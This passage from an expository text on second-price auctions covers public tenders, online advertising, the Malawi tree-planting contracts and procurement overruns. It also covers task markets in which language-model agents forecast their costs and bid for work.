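The revenue problem in that example requires at least two items, so it cannot explain why second-price tenders for a single contract are rare. New Zealand's experience suggests what may be a better explanation. An official who pays 55 when the winner's written offer was 40 appears to have wasted 15. In a first-price auction, the same firm might have bid 55, and nobody would have known it would accept 40. The public might therefore prefer the first-price auction even if both cost the same on average.

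An organiser that wants the benefits of the second-price rule can also hold an open auction. Open auctions were in use long before Vickrey wrote and became more important after New Zealand's sale. In 1994, the US government began selling spectrum through auctions that kept bidding open on many licences at once. Milgrom (2004), who helped to design them, reports in *Putting Auction Theory to Work* that auction theorists' designs had been used in more than $100 billion of sales worldwide by the end of 2001.

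Online auctions made the open format practical for bidders who can't all be present at once. On eBay, a bidder can name a maximum price and let a program raise the bid only as far as necessary. In 1998, Lucking-Reiley entered a maximum of $800 for used software and won it for $550. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that this differs slightly from a sealed second-price auction, because bidders can usually raise their maximum later. But the price still depends on the best losing bid, so Vickrey's principle is much more common than the sealed version of his auction.

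### Online advertising

The second-price rule has had its largest test in online advertising, where software runs an auction each time a user loads a page or enters a search. In 2014, Varian and Harris described three designs then in use. Google and Microsoft sold search advertisements by generalised second-price auction, in which honest bidding is not a dominant strategy. Exchanges for display advertisements, such as banners on news sites, generally used the ordinary second-price auction. Facebook used the generalised Vickrey auction (GVA).

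Google considered the GVA for search advertisements in 2002, a few months after it introduced the generalised second-price auction, but decided against it because its engineers were busy with the fast-growing existing system, the GVA was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids above the amounts they were used to. In late 2012, Google adopted a modified GVA for advertisements that it matches to the text of a web page. These advertisements sometimes competed on display exchanges, where honest bidding was the best strategy, so it helped that Google's own auction now gave advertisers a reason to bid honestly too. Varian and Harris, who both worked at Google, wrote that the new system seemed to be working well.

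The display exchanges then abandoned the second-price rule. According to *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026), AppNexus, Index Exchange and OpenX began switching to first-price auctions in 2017 and finished in 2018. Google's exchange had also switched by the end of 2019.

Money was one reason for the switch to first-price auctions. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021) traces the change to publishers who saw gaps between the two highest bids, sometimes as much as 70 per cent, and wanted to collect the difference. Lack of trust was another reason. Advertisers complained about the minimum prices publishers had set to close the gap, and critics accused Google of using a "last look", which meant acting after seeing competing bids. A first-price auction made the price easier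 to check because the winner paid what it had bid.

Revenue equivalence suggests that publishers should not have gained on average from the change to first-price auctions once advertisers adjusted their bids. *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?* (2020) explains why an exchange might still want to change. If some exchanges do not use the first-price rule, at least one of those exchanges can increase its share of the revenue by adopting it.

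Suppose two exchanges of equal size sell to the same two advertisers, whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 90. Each advertiser uses the same bidding rule on both exchanges.

| Rules used by the exchanges | Equilibrium bid | Average revenue per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Both second-price | The full value | 30 on each |
| One first-price, one second-price | Two-thirds of the value | 40 on the first-price exchange, 20 on the other |
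| Both first-price | Half the value | 30 on each |

The first exchange to change to first-price auctions gains 10 because advertisers lower their bids only part of the way, on both exchanges. The other exchange then has to change too to recover its loss, and both end up earning what they did at the start. If advertisers bid separately for each exchange, neither exchange would gain from changing. The popularity of first-price auctions in this market therefore does not show that they raise more money overall.

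Later events broadly fit this account. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) cites studies that found lower bids after the change, and some exchanges reported significant losses of revenue. Advertisers took time to adjust. They also needed to know more about their rivals in first-price auctions, and Google began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won after each auction.

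In 2019 Google responded to large gaps between bids for search advertisements by randomising some auction results (van Tartwijk, 2026, *Randomizing in Search Ad Auctions to Extract Revenue from Runaway Winners*). If the two highest scores were close enough, the runner-up sometimes took the top position. Lawyers suing Google said that in some cases an advertiser had to bid 3.7 times as much as the runner-up to be sure of the top position.

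In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google was a monopolist. He treated Google's control over advertising prices, including through this randomisation, as direct evidence of monopoly power. Google's economic expert had argued that randomising gave users a wider variety of advertisements and disputed that prices had risen. The court's remedies have begun to require Google to be more open about the auctions.

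Google has not disclosed exactly how its rule works, so van Tartwijk studies a simpler one for a single advertising position, with payments that make honest bidding a dominant strategy. With two advertisers, the higher bidder is certain to win only if it bids more than twice as much as the other. Otherwise each has an even chance. If one advertiser bids 10, its rival has an even chance if it bids between 5 and 20, and is certain to win if it bids more than 20. To make honest bidding the rival's best strategy, the auction must charge it an average of 2.5 for the even chance and another 10 for certainty. A rival that bids 100 therefore pays 12.5, compared with 10 in a second-price auction. If certainty required a bid 3.7 times as high as the other, the rival would pay almost 20.

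Randomising raises less revenue than a second-price auction when the bids are close. If the two advertisers bid 10 and 12, it brings in 5.5 on average instead of 10. The rule can therefore raise more revenue only if one advertiser is often far ahead. According to van Tartwijk, this is plausible for search advertising, where most advertisers are a poor match for a given search and a few are a very good match.

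An ordinary second-price auction can charge a strong advertiser more only by raising the reserve price, which may exclude all the weaker bidders. Van Tartwijk finds that randomising can then increase both revenue and the total gain, because the position still gets filled when no strong advertiser takes part. But the strongest advertisers pay more, and the advertisements users see are less relevant.

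### Tree-planting contracts in Malawi

We can't learn much from these sales about whether a truthful auction gives work to the right agents. Jack (2013), in *Private Information and the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies in Malawi*, tested this with real contracts. The World Agroforestry Centre, a research organisation, wanted to pay farmers to plant trees on their own land. Each contract required a farmer to plant 50 seedlings on half an acre. The organisation counted the surviving trees four times over three years and paid for each one.

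Jack randomly divided 433 landholders between an auction and a lottery. In the auction, the lowest bidders won and were each paid the lowest losing bid. If a buyer had two identical tasks for agents A, B and C, whose costs are 40, 55 and 70, this rule would give A and B one task each and pay them 70 each. No landholder could win more than one contract, so a winner could not affect its own price and honest bidding was a dominant strategy.

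Field staff explained the rules with examples and told the bidders that their best strategy was to bid the lowest price they would accept. The invitations did not say what the meeting was about, to make collusion harder. The budget of 1.05 million kwacha paid for 85 contracts, each worth 12,000 kwacha (about $86) if every tree survived. Jack then offered the same price to everyone in the lottery group and drew winners from those who accepted.

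| | Auction | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 228 | 205 |
| Share willing to accept 12,000 kwacha | 37% | More than 99% |
| Contracts awarded | 85 | 91 |
| Trees alive after three years, out of 50 | About 21 | About 16 |
| Organisation's cost per surviving tree | $8.44 | $10.95 |

After three years, landholders chosen by auction had on average 5.2 more living trees, or 33 per cent more, than those chosen by lottery, though the data are consistent with a difference of anywhere from about 1 to 10 trees. The organisation paid both groups the same amount per tree, but it also spent $125 per contract on training, seedlings and monitoring. Because fewer trees survived in the lottery group, each surviving tree there was 30 per cent more expensive.

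Tree survival is an indirect sign of cost. A landholder will look after another tree only if the payment is worth the effort, so those who need less effort per tree should keep more trees alive. If they also give up less by setting aside the land, they should submit lower bids. Jack could not check costs directly, because families rarely rented land and market prices were a poor guide to what the land was worth to them.

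The result supports the auction's choice of landholders more than the honesty of their bids. If everyone had bid honestly, about 37 per cent of the lottery group should have accepted 12,000 kwacha, but all except one did. The two groups were too similar for chance differences between them to explain this. People in the auction may have overstated their costs, as many of Ehrhart and Ott's subjects did, or people in the lottery may have accepted a contract that cost them more than it paid. Using market prices, Jack estimated that the contract cost a household with spare land about 19,600 kwacha. This is close to the median bid of 20,000, which favours the second explanation, but Jack does not settle the question.

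If all the bidders overstated their costs by similar amounts, the auction could still have picked the right people, but the price may have been too high. If nearly everyone would accept 12,000 kwacha, the organisation might have found enough landholders at a lower fixed price, though a lower payment per tree could have led them to take less care of the trees.

A random draw is also a weak benchmark. Jack used data from the lottery group to simulate choosing landholders by characteristics such as household size, land and tree-planting experience. The auction did better than these simple rules. A formula that used all the survey data did better than the auction, but Jack had fitted it to the same results it was predicting, and an organisation starting a new programme would not have those results. The auction's advantage over the simpler formulas also shrank over the three years, which suggests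 that landholders knew more about their near-term costs than about later ones.

### When the lowest bid leads to overruns

About a quarter of the landholders in Malawi gave up their contracts before the three years were over, at similar rates in both groups. The organisation did not have to pay them for trees that had died. A contractor who abandons a half-built road costs a government more, and choosing the lowest bid can make abandonment more likely.

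Suppose there is an even chance that a job will cost 20 more than normal, and the winner finds out just before it starts work. Firm A's normal cost is 40 and it always finishes its jobs, so its average cost is 50 and it should bid 50. Firm D's normal cost is 45, but it will walk away if the job becomes unprofitable. D should bid 45, because it never expects to pay for an overrun. In a second-price auction, D wins and the buyer agrees to pay it 50. Half the time, D abandons the job. Both firms have bid in their own best interests, but the buyer has chosen the one that is less likely to finish and would have higher costs if it did.

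Some governments deal with this by not always choosing the lowest bid. Stähler and Tulli (2026), in *The Costs and Benefits of Mediocrity*, study an Italian system where the rule depends on the number of bidders. The lowest bid wins if there are few bidders, but if there are many, the winner depends on how the bids compare with their average. Firms don't know in advance which rule will apply. In a simple version of an average-based rule, the bid closest to the average wins, so bids of 40, 55 and 70 would give the job to the firm that bid 55.

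In Stähler and Tulli's model, a firm gains less by cutting its price when the lowest bid may not win. Firms therefore add larger margins, which can cover an overrun. Suppose a job normally costs 40 and overruns by 20. A firm that receives 55 would lose 5 by completing it, but a firm that receives 65 would still make 5. Using the average-bid rule more often makes more firms willing to finish their work, but it also raises the price the government pays and makes low-cost firms less likely to win.

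Stähler and Tulli simulated a market with the main features of Italian procurement to see which effect was larger. More firms became willing to complete their contracts, but the number of completed contracts rose only a little, not enough to make up for the higher costs and payments. The result depends on how common and large overruns are, and on what an unfinished project costs the public. A government that can require a deposit from the winner could discourage firms like D without giving up the lowest bid.

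## Task markets among software agents

People often fail to see that bidding their true cost is their best strategy in a second-price auction, but a programmer can work this out once and write a program that always does it. This is one reason computer scientists took up these auctions for assigning work among programs with different owners, for instance when one firm needs a calculation done and several others have idle machines. Another reason is that each program only has to send one number per task.

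A company may also hold an auction among its own programs. These programs keep no profit, so they gain nothing by misreporting their costs. The auction then only computes an assignment, and the company can leave out the payments. The proof that agents do best by bidding their true costs matters when the agents have different owners who keep what the agents earn.

### Early systems and the cost of finding out

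Bidding among programs is much older than language models. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) recall in *MarketBench* that early researchers in distributed artificial intelligence used contracts and bids to share out tasks. In 1988, K. Eric Drexler and Mark Miller proposed that programs should buy processor time and storage from one another. The Spawn system, which Carl Waldspurger and colleagues described in 1992, tried this on a network of computers. It used sealed-bid second-price auctions to sell time on idle machines to programs with budgets.

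In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm listed limitations of second-price auctions among software agents. Most of them, such as collusion, invented bids and costs that depend on other bidders' information, also affect human bidders. But he also pointed out that a program may need computation to determine its own cost. A delivery firm's program, for example, must plan a route to calculate what another delivery would cost.

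Suppose agent A's cost is equally likely to be 30 or 50, and A can find out which by spending 2 on computation. If A does not find out, it should bid its average cost of 40.

| B's bid | A's average gain without computing | A's average gain after computing |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 15 | 13 |
| 42 | 2 | 4 |

If B bids 55, A wins whatever its own cost is, so A wastes 2 by computing that cost. If B bids 42, computing it lets A avoid the task if it would cost 50. A still does best by bidding honestly once it has decided how much to find out about its cost, but to make that decision it has to guess what B will bid.

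### Do language models know their own costs?

A language model's cost depends largely on how many tokens, or pieces of words, it reads and writes. For each of 93 software problems, Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to estimate their chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens they would need. The researchers then compared these forecasts with the results of actual attempts.

All six models used more tokens than they forecast. Gemini 3 Pro Preview forecast about 1,800 tokens per problem but used about 56,000. The models' forecasts of success were also poor, as three models with the same success rate show.

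| Model | Average declared chance of success | Actual success rate | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |

In these auctions, each model competed alone against a random reserve price between $0 and $1. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated its bid from its forecasts, assuming payment on success and a penalty of $2 for failure. An agent with cost c and chance of success p breaks even at a bid of

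(c + 2(1 − p))/p.

At GPT-5.2's average declared chance of 63.2 per cent, the penalty alone raises this bid to $1.16, more than any reserve price. At its actual success rate, the penalty would have added only $0.48. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $0.006 per task, compared with the $0.385 it could have earned with perfect predictions of which problems it could solve. Because a formula set the bids, the shortfall came entirely from inaccurate predictions, not dishonesty.

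Telling each model about its past performance improved its forecasts, but average profit hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. A model can learn that it usually solves four problems in five without learning to predict which ones it will fail.

The buyer may also be unable to tell whether the work is correct. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adapts Porter and colleagues' payment on success to cases where the buyer's test of an answer is sometimes wrong. An agent then does best to bid according to its chance of passing the test, which may differ from its chance of answering correctly.

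### Learning the cost by doing the work

An agent that cannot predict its cost may still learn it from experience. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a platform that buys answers to a long series of similar questions from competing language-model providers. The user sets a minimum average quality, such as a minimum share of correct answers.

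The platform first gives every provider one question at a high fixed price, and it occasionally pays the same price to test providers it has seldom used. It sends every other question to the lowest bidder among the providers that may still meet the standard, after making an allowance in favour of those it has tried less often. It pays the winner the highest bid that would still have won, up to the fixed price.

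Each provider's best bid is its average cost so far, but this result is weaker than the usual one, in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy. A provider that wins a question learns about its own costs and changes its chances in later rounds, so a low bid might benefit it later. The proof assumes that providers do not know how many questions will follow and judge each strategy by its worst case, in which the current question may be the last. If they know the number, honest bidding is only an approximate equilibrium, although the possible gain per question from deviating shrinks towards zero.

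Rontogiannis and colleagues simulated 70,000 questions on each of two tests, using recorded answers from small Llama and Qwen models. They programmed the providers to bid their average costs, which they estimated by assuming that listed prices were 25 per cent above cost.

| Result at the end of the simulation | School mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| Providers meeting the standard | 3 | 2 |
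| Questions sent to the cheapest of them | 96% | 97% |
| Payment compared with that provider's cost | 71% higher | 10% higher |
| Payment compared with its listed price | 37% higher | 12% lower |

The payments in the table exclude the test questions. With these included, the user paid 51 per cent more than the listed price in mathematics and 10 per cent less in science. The difference comes from competition. In mathematics, the next-cheapest provider that met the standard was much more expensive, so the second-price rule left the winner a large profit.

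Learning was also slow. The best provider became the most used only after about 10,000 mathematics questions and 30,000 science questions. Such a platform would suit a firm with a lot of routine work that is easy to check, but not one with a single task to assign.

### Auctions inside one system

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, use an auction to divide a problem among language models. A planning model splits the problem into steps, and each candidate model declares how confident it is that it can do a step. The system adjusts this figure using data on how often such declarations prove correct. It then gives the step to the model with the highest score,

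p^γ − β × cost,

where p is the adjusted confidence. The number γ, which is at most 1, can make differences between high levels of confidence matter less, and β sets the weight given to cost. The models do not declare their costs, which the system calculates from token prices and speed.

Agora does not pay the winners, so the proof that bidders in a second-price auction do best by bidding truthfully does not apply. If the models belonged to firms that earned money from each step, every firm would want its model to declare complete confidence. Within one system, the problem is unintended overconfidence, which the adjustment can reduce. The auction did better than the best single model on all five tests with the adjustment, though on one by only 0.2 percentage points, and did worse on four of them without it.

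Only part of the reported improvement came from the auction itself. On 2,000 questions from a range of academic subjects, the stronger model alone answered 68.1 per cent correctly. Splitting the questions into steps raised this to 70.0 per cent, and adding the auction raised it to 71.9 per cent. But Zhou and colleagues got the last figure by telling the system which answers had been correct as it went along. Without this feedback, accuracy was 70.7 per cent.

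These tests gave cost almost no weight. On a visual mathematics test, raising β from 0.001 to 0.5 increased the cheaper model's share of the work from 21.5 to 78.5 per cent and lowered accuracy from 55.3 to 51.1 per cent.

Fradkin and Krishnan compared bidding with central assignment more directly. They ran a market among their six models in which the operator paid all the computing costs and used the bids only to choose a model. The market solved 29 of 50 software problems, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 alone. They then replaced the bidding with a single model that read the problems and assigned the work. The models solved 27 problems under this central router and 23 in a repeat of the market. The market's initial advantage seems to have come from having several models available rather than from the bidding. However, the test had only 50 problems, and the two market runs differed by six,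 more than the five-problem gap between the first run and GPT-5.2 alone.

### A chain of auctions

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, study agents that do earn profits. Each agent buys an unfinished piece of work, improves it and sells it to the next. The agent that completes the task collects the final reward. The highest bid wins because the agents are buying.

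Suppose a finished task is worth 100, and the one remaining step would cost agent X 10 and agent Y 25. The unfinished work is then worth 90 to X and 75 to Y. Gemp and colleagues compare three rules for selling it.

| Rule | X pays | The seller receives | The platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Its own bid, just over 75 if X knows Y's value | The same amount | 0 |
| Second-price | 75 | 90 | 15 |
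| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 75 | 75 | 0 |

If Y is absent, X pays little or nothing under any of the three rules. The platform still gives the seller 90 under the second-price rule, but the seller receives almost nothing under the other two. An agent that expects to receive almost nothing will not do the earlier step. The payment in a single auction only divides the gain between buyer and agent, but in a chain the price of one step also funds the step before it, so a low price can stop the work.

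The second-price version avoids this problem, but the platform has to pay a subsidy. X's bid sets what the seller receives but not what X pays, so X and the seller could agree on an enormous bid and share the subsidy. In 2020, Chang and colleagues proposed avoiding subsidies by assuming that every agent has an exact copy. The two highest bids are then equal, so the buyer pays the full value and the seller receives it. But the winner makes no profit, and no owner would want to create a copy that competes with its own agent.

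Gemp and colleagues tested all three rules on a simulated network of translators. A direct French–English translation cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02, and each completed job earned $1. With one agent for each pair of languages, the first-price and credit-conserving markets collapsed, and the second-price market needed subsidies, such as $0.88 on one sale. With four agents for each pair, whose costs differed slightly, all three rules led to high success rates.

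The experimenters imposed honest bids under the second-price and credit-conserving rules, so this test does not show whether agents would learn to bid honestly. The study's four learning methods apply only to the first-price agents, which had to learn how far below their values to bid.

The most successful method, mirror descent, lowers an agent's bid after a win and raises it after a loss. Thompson sampling chooses bids around its estimate of the lowest winning bid, so it loses about half the time even when the estimate is right. PPO did well at first but then bid too little, because it compared each profit with its past average. When competition grew, it treated the small profit from a necessary higher bid as a failure.

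Gemp and colleagues used only first-price auctions in their tests with language models. The next table compares the market, where every agent used the same small model, with that model alone and with a larger model alone. The market figures are for mirror descent.

| Test | Market | Small model alone | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News research: success rate | 73.4% | 48.4% | 78.8% |
| News research: cost per task | 0.10¢ | 0.03¢ | 1.06¢ |
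| Linked factual questions: success rate | 85.0% | 84.8% | 91.2% |
| Linked factual questions: cost per task | 0.34¢ | 0.04¢ | 1.68¢ |

In the news test, the market achieved most of the larger model's improvement at about a tenth of its cost, and the active agents made a profit. In the other test, the market cost eight times as much as the small model alone for the same accuracy.

Most of that extra cost came from a separate model that rated how useful each agent would be at every step. This model also did some of the coordination. In the news test, its instructions were to rate the agent that writes the final answer near zero until the others had collected the necessary facts. Some of the market's success may therefore be due to central direction. On difficult mathematics problems, the auction also beat a central router, by 74.8 to 72.6 per cent, with a similar number of corrections per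 problem.

### Language models as bidders

An owner can fix an agent's bidding rule in ordinary code. If the owner leaves the bidding to a language model, the model has to identify honest bidding as its best strategy. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of five models in simulated sales with three bidders. The table shows the average difference between bid and value in sealed second-price auctions, as a percentage of the average value.

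| Bidder | Average error | Usual direction of errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | Above value |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | Below value |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | Above value |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | Below value |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | Almost no errors |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | Below value |

GPT-4o bid within 2 per cent of its value 31 per cent of the time, roughly as often as Kagel and Levin's subjects bid honestly. The figure for people is an estimate based on the published results, so small differences from it mean little. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's other bids were too low, whereas people mostly bid too much. If models make the same mistake in procurement, they will overstate their costs. However, people's errors did not simply reverse between sales and procurement, so models' errors may not either.

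Like people, the models generally did better with an ascending clock than with sealed bids. In auctions where the bidders' values were related, GPT-4o's average error was 10.7 per cent with sealed bids and 0.8 per cent with a clock. GPT-5-mini produced no usable clock bids because it output the best strategy instead of a response at each price.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) examined how to reduce these errors in four models. With sealed bids and values of up to $49, the models bid below value by an average of $0.50 to $5.30. With a clock, this fell to $0.10 to $1.20. The clock did not show when rivals left, so the models could not have improved by watching them.

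The models' written plans help explain the low bids. The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to leave room for a profit, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. Zhu and colleagues tried adding different explanations to the instructions for sealed bids.

| Addition to the instructions | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
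| A description of what happens if you win or lose | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Think about what your opponents will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |

The first two additions helped, though the evidence falls just short of statistical significance after a correction for all twenty changes Zhu and colleagues tried. The models bid worse when asked to think about their opponents.

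The evidence is more favourable for markets without prices, where a procedure matches participants with one another. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that language models follow the designer's intentions more consistently than people do in these markets. Zhu and colleagues also tested more capable models and found that those already bidding close to their values had little to gain from extra explanation. An owner using such a model will probably find it harder to estimate what a task will cost than to decide what to bid.
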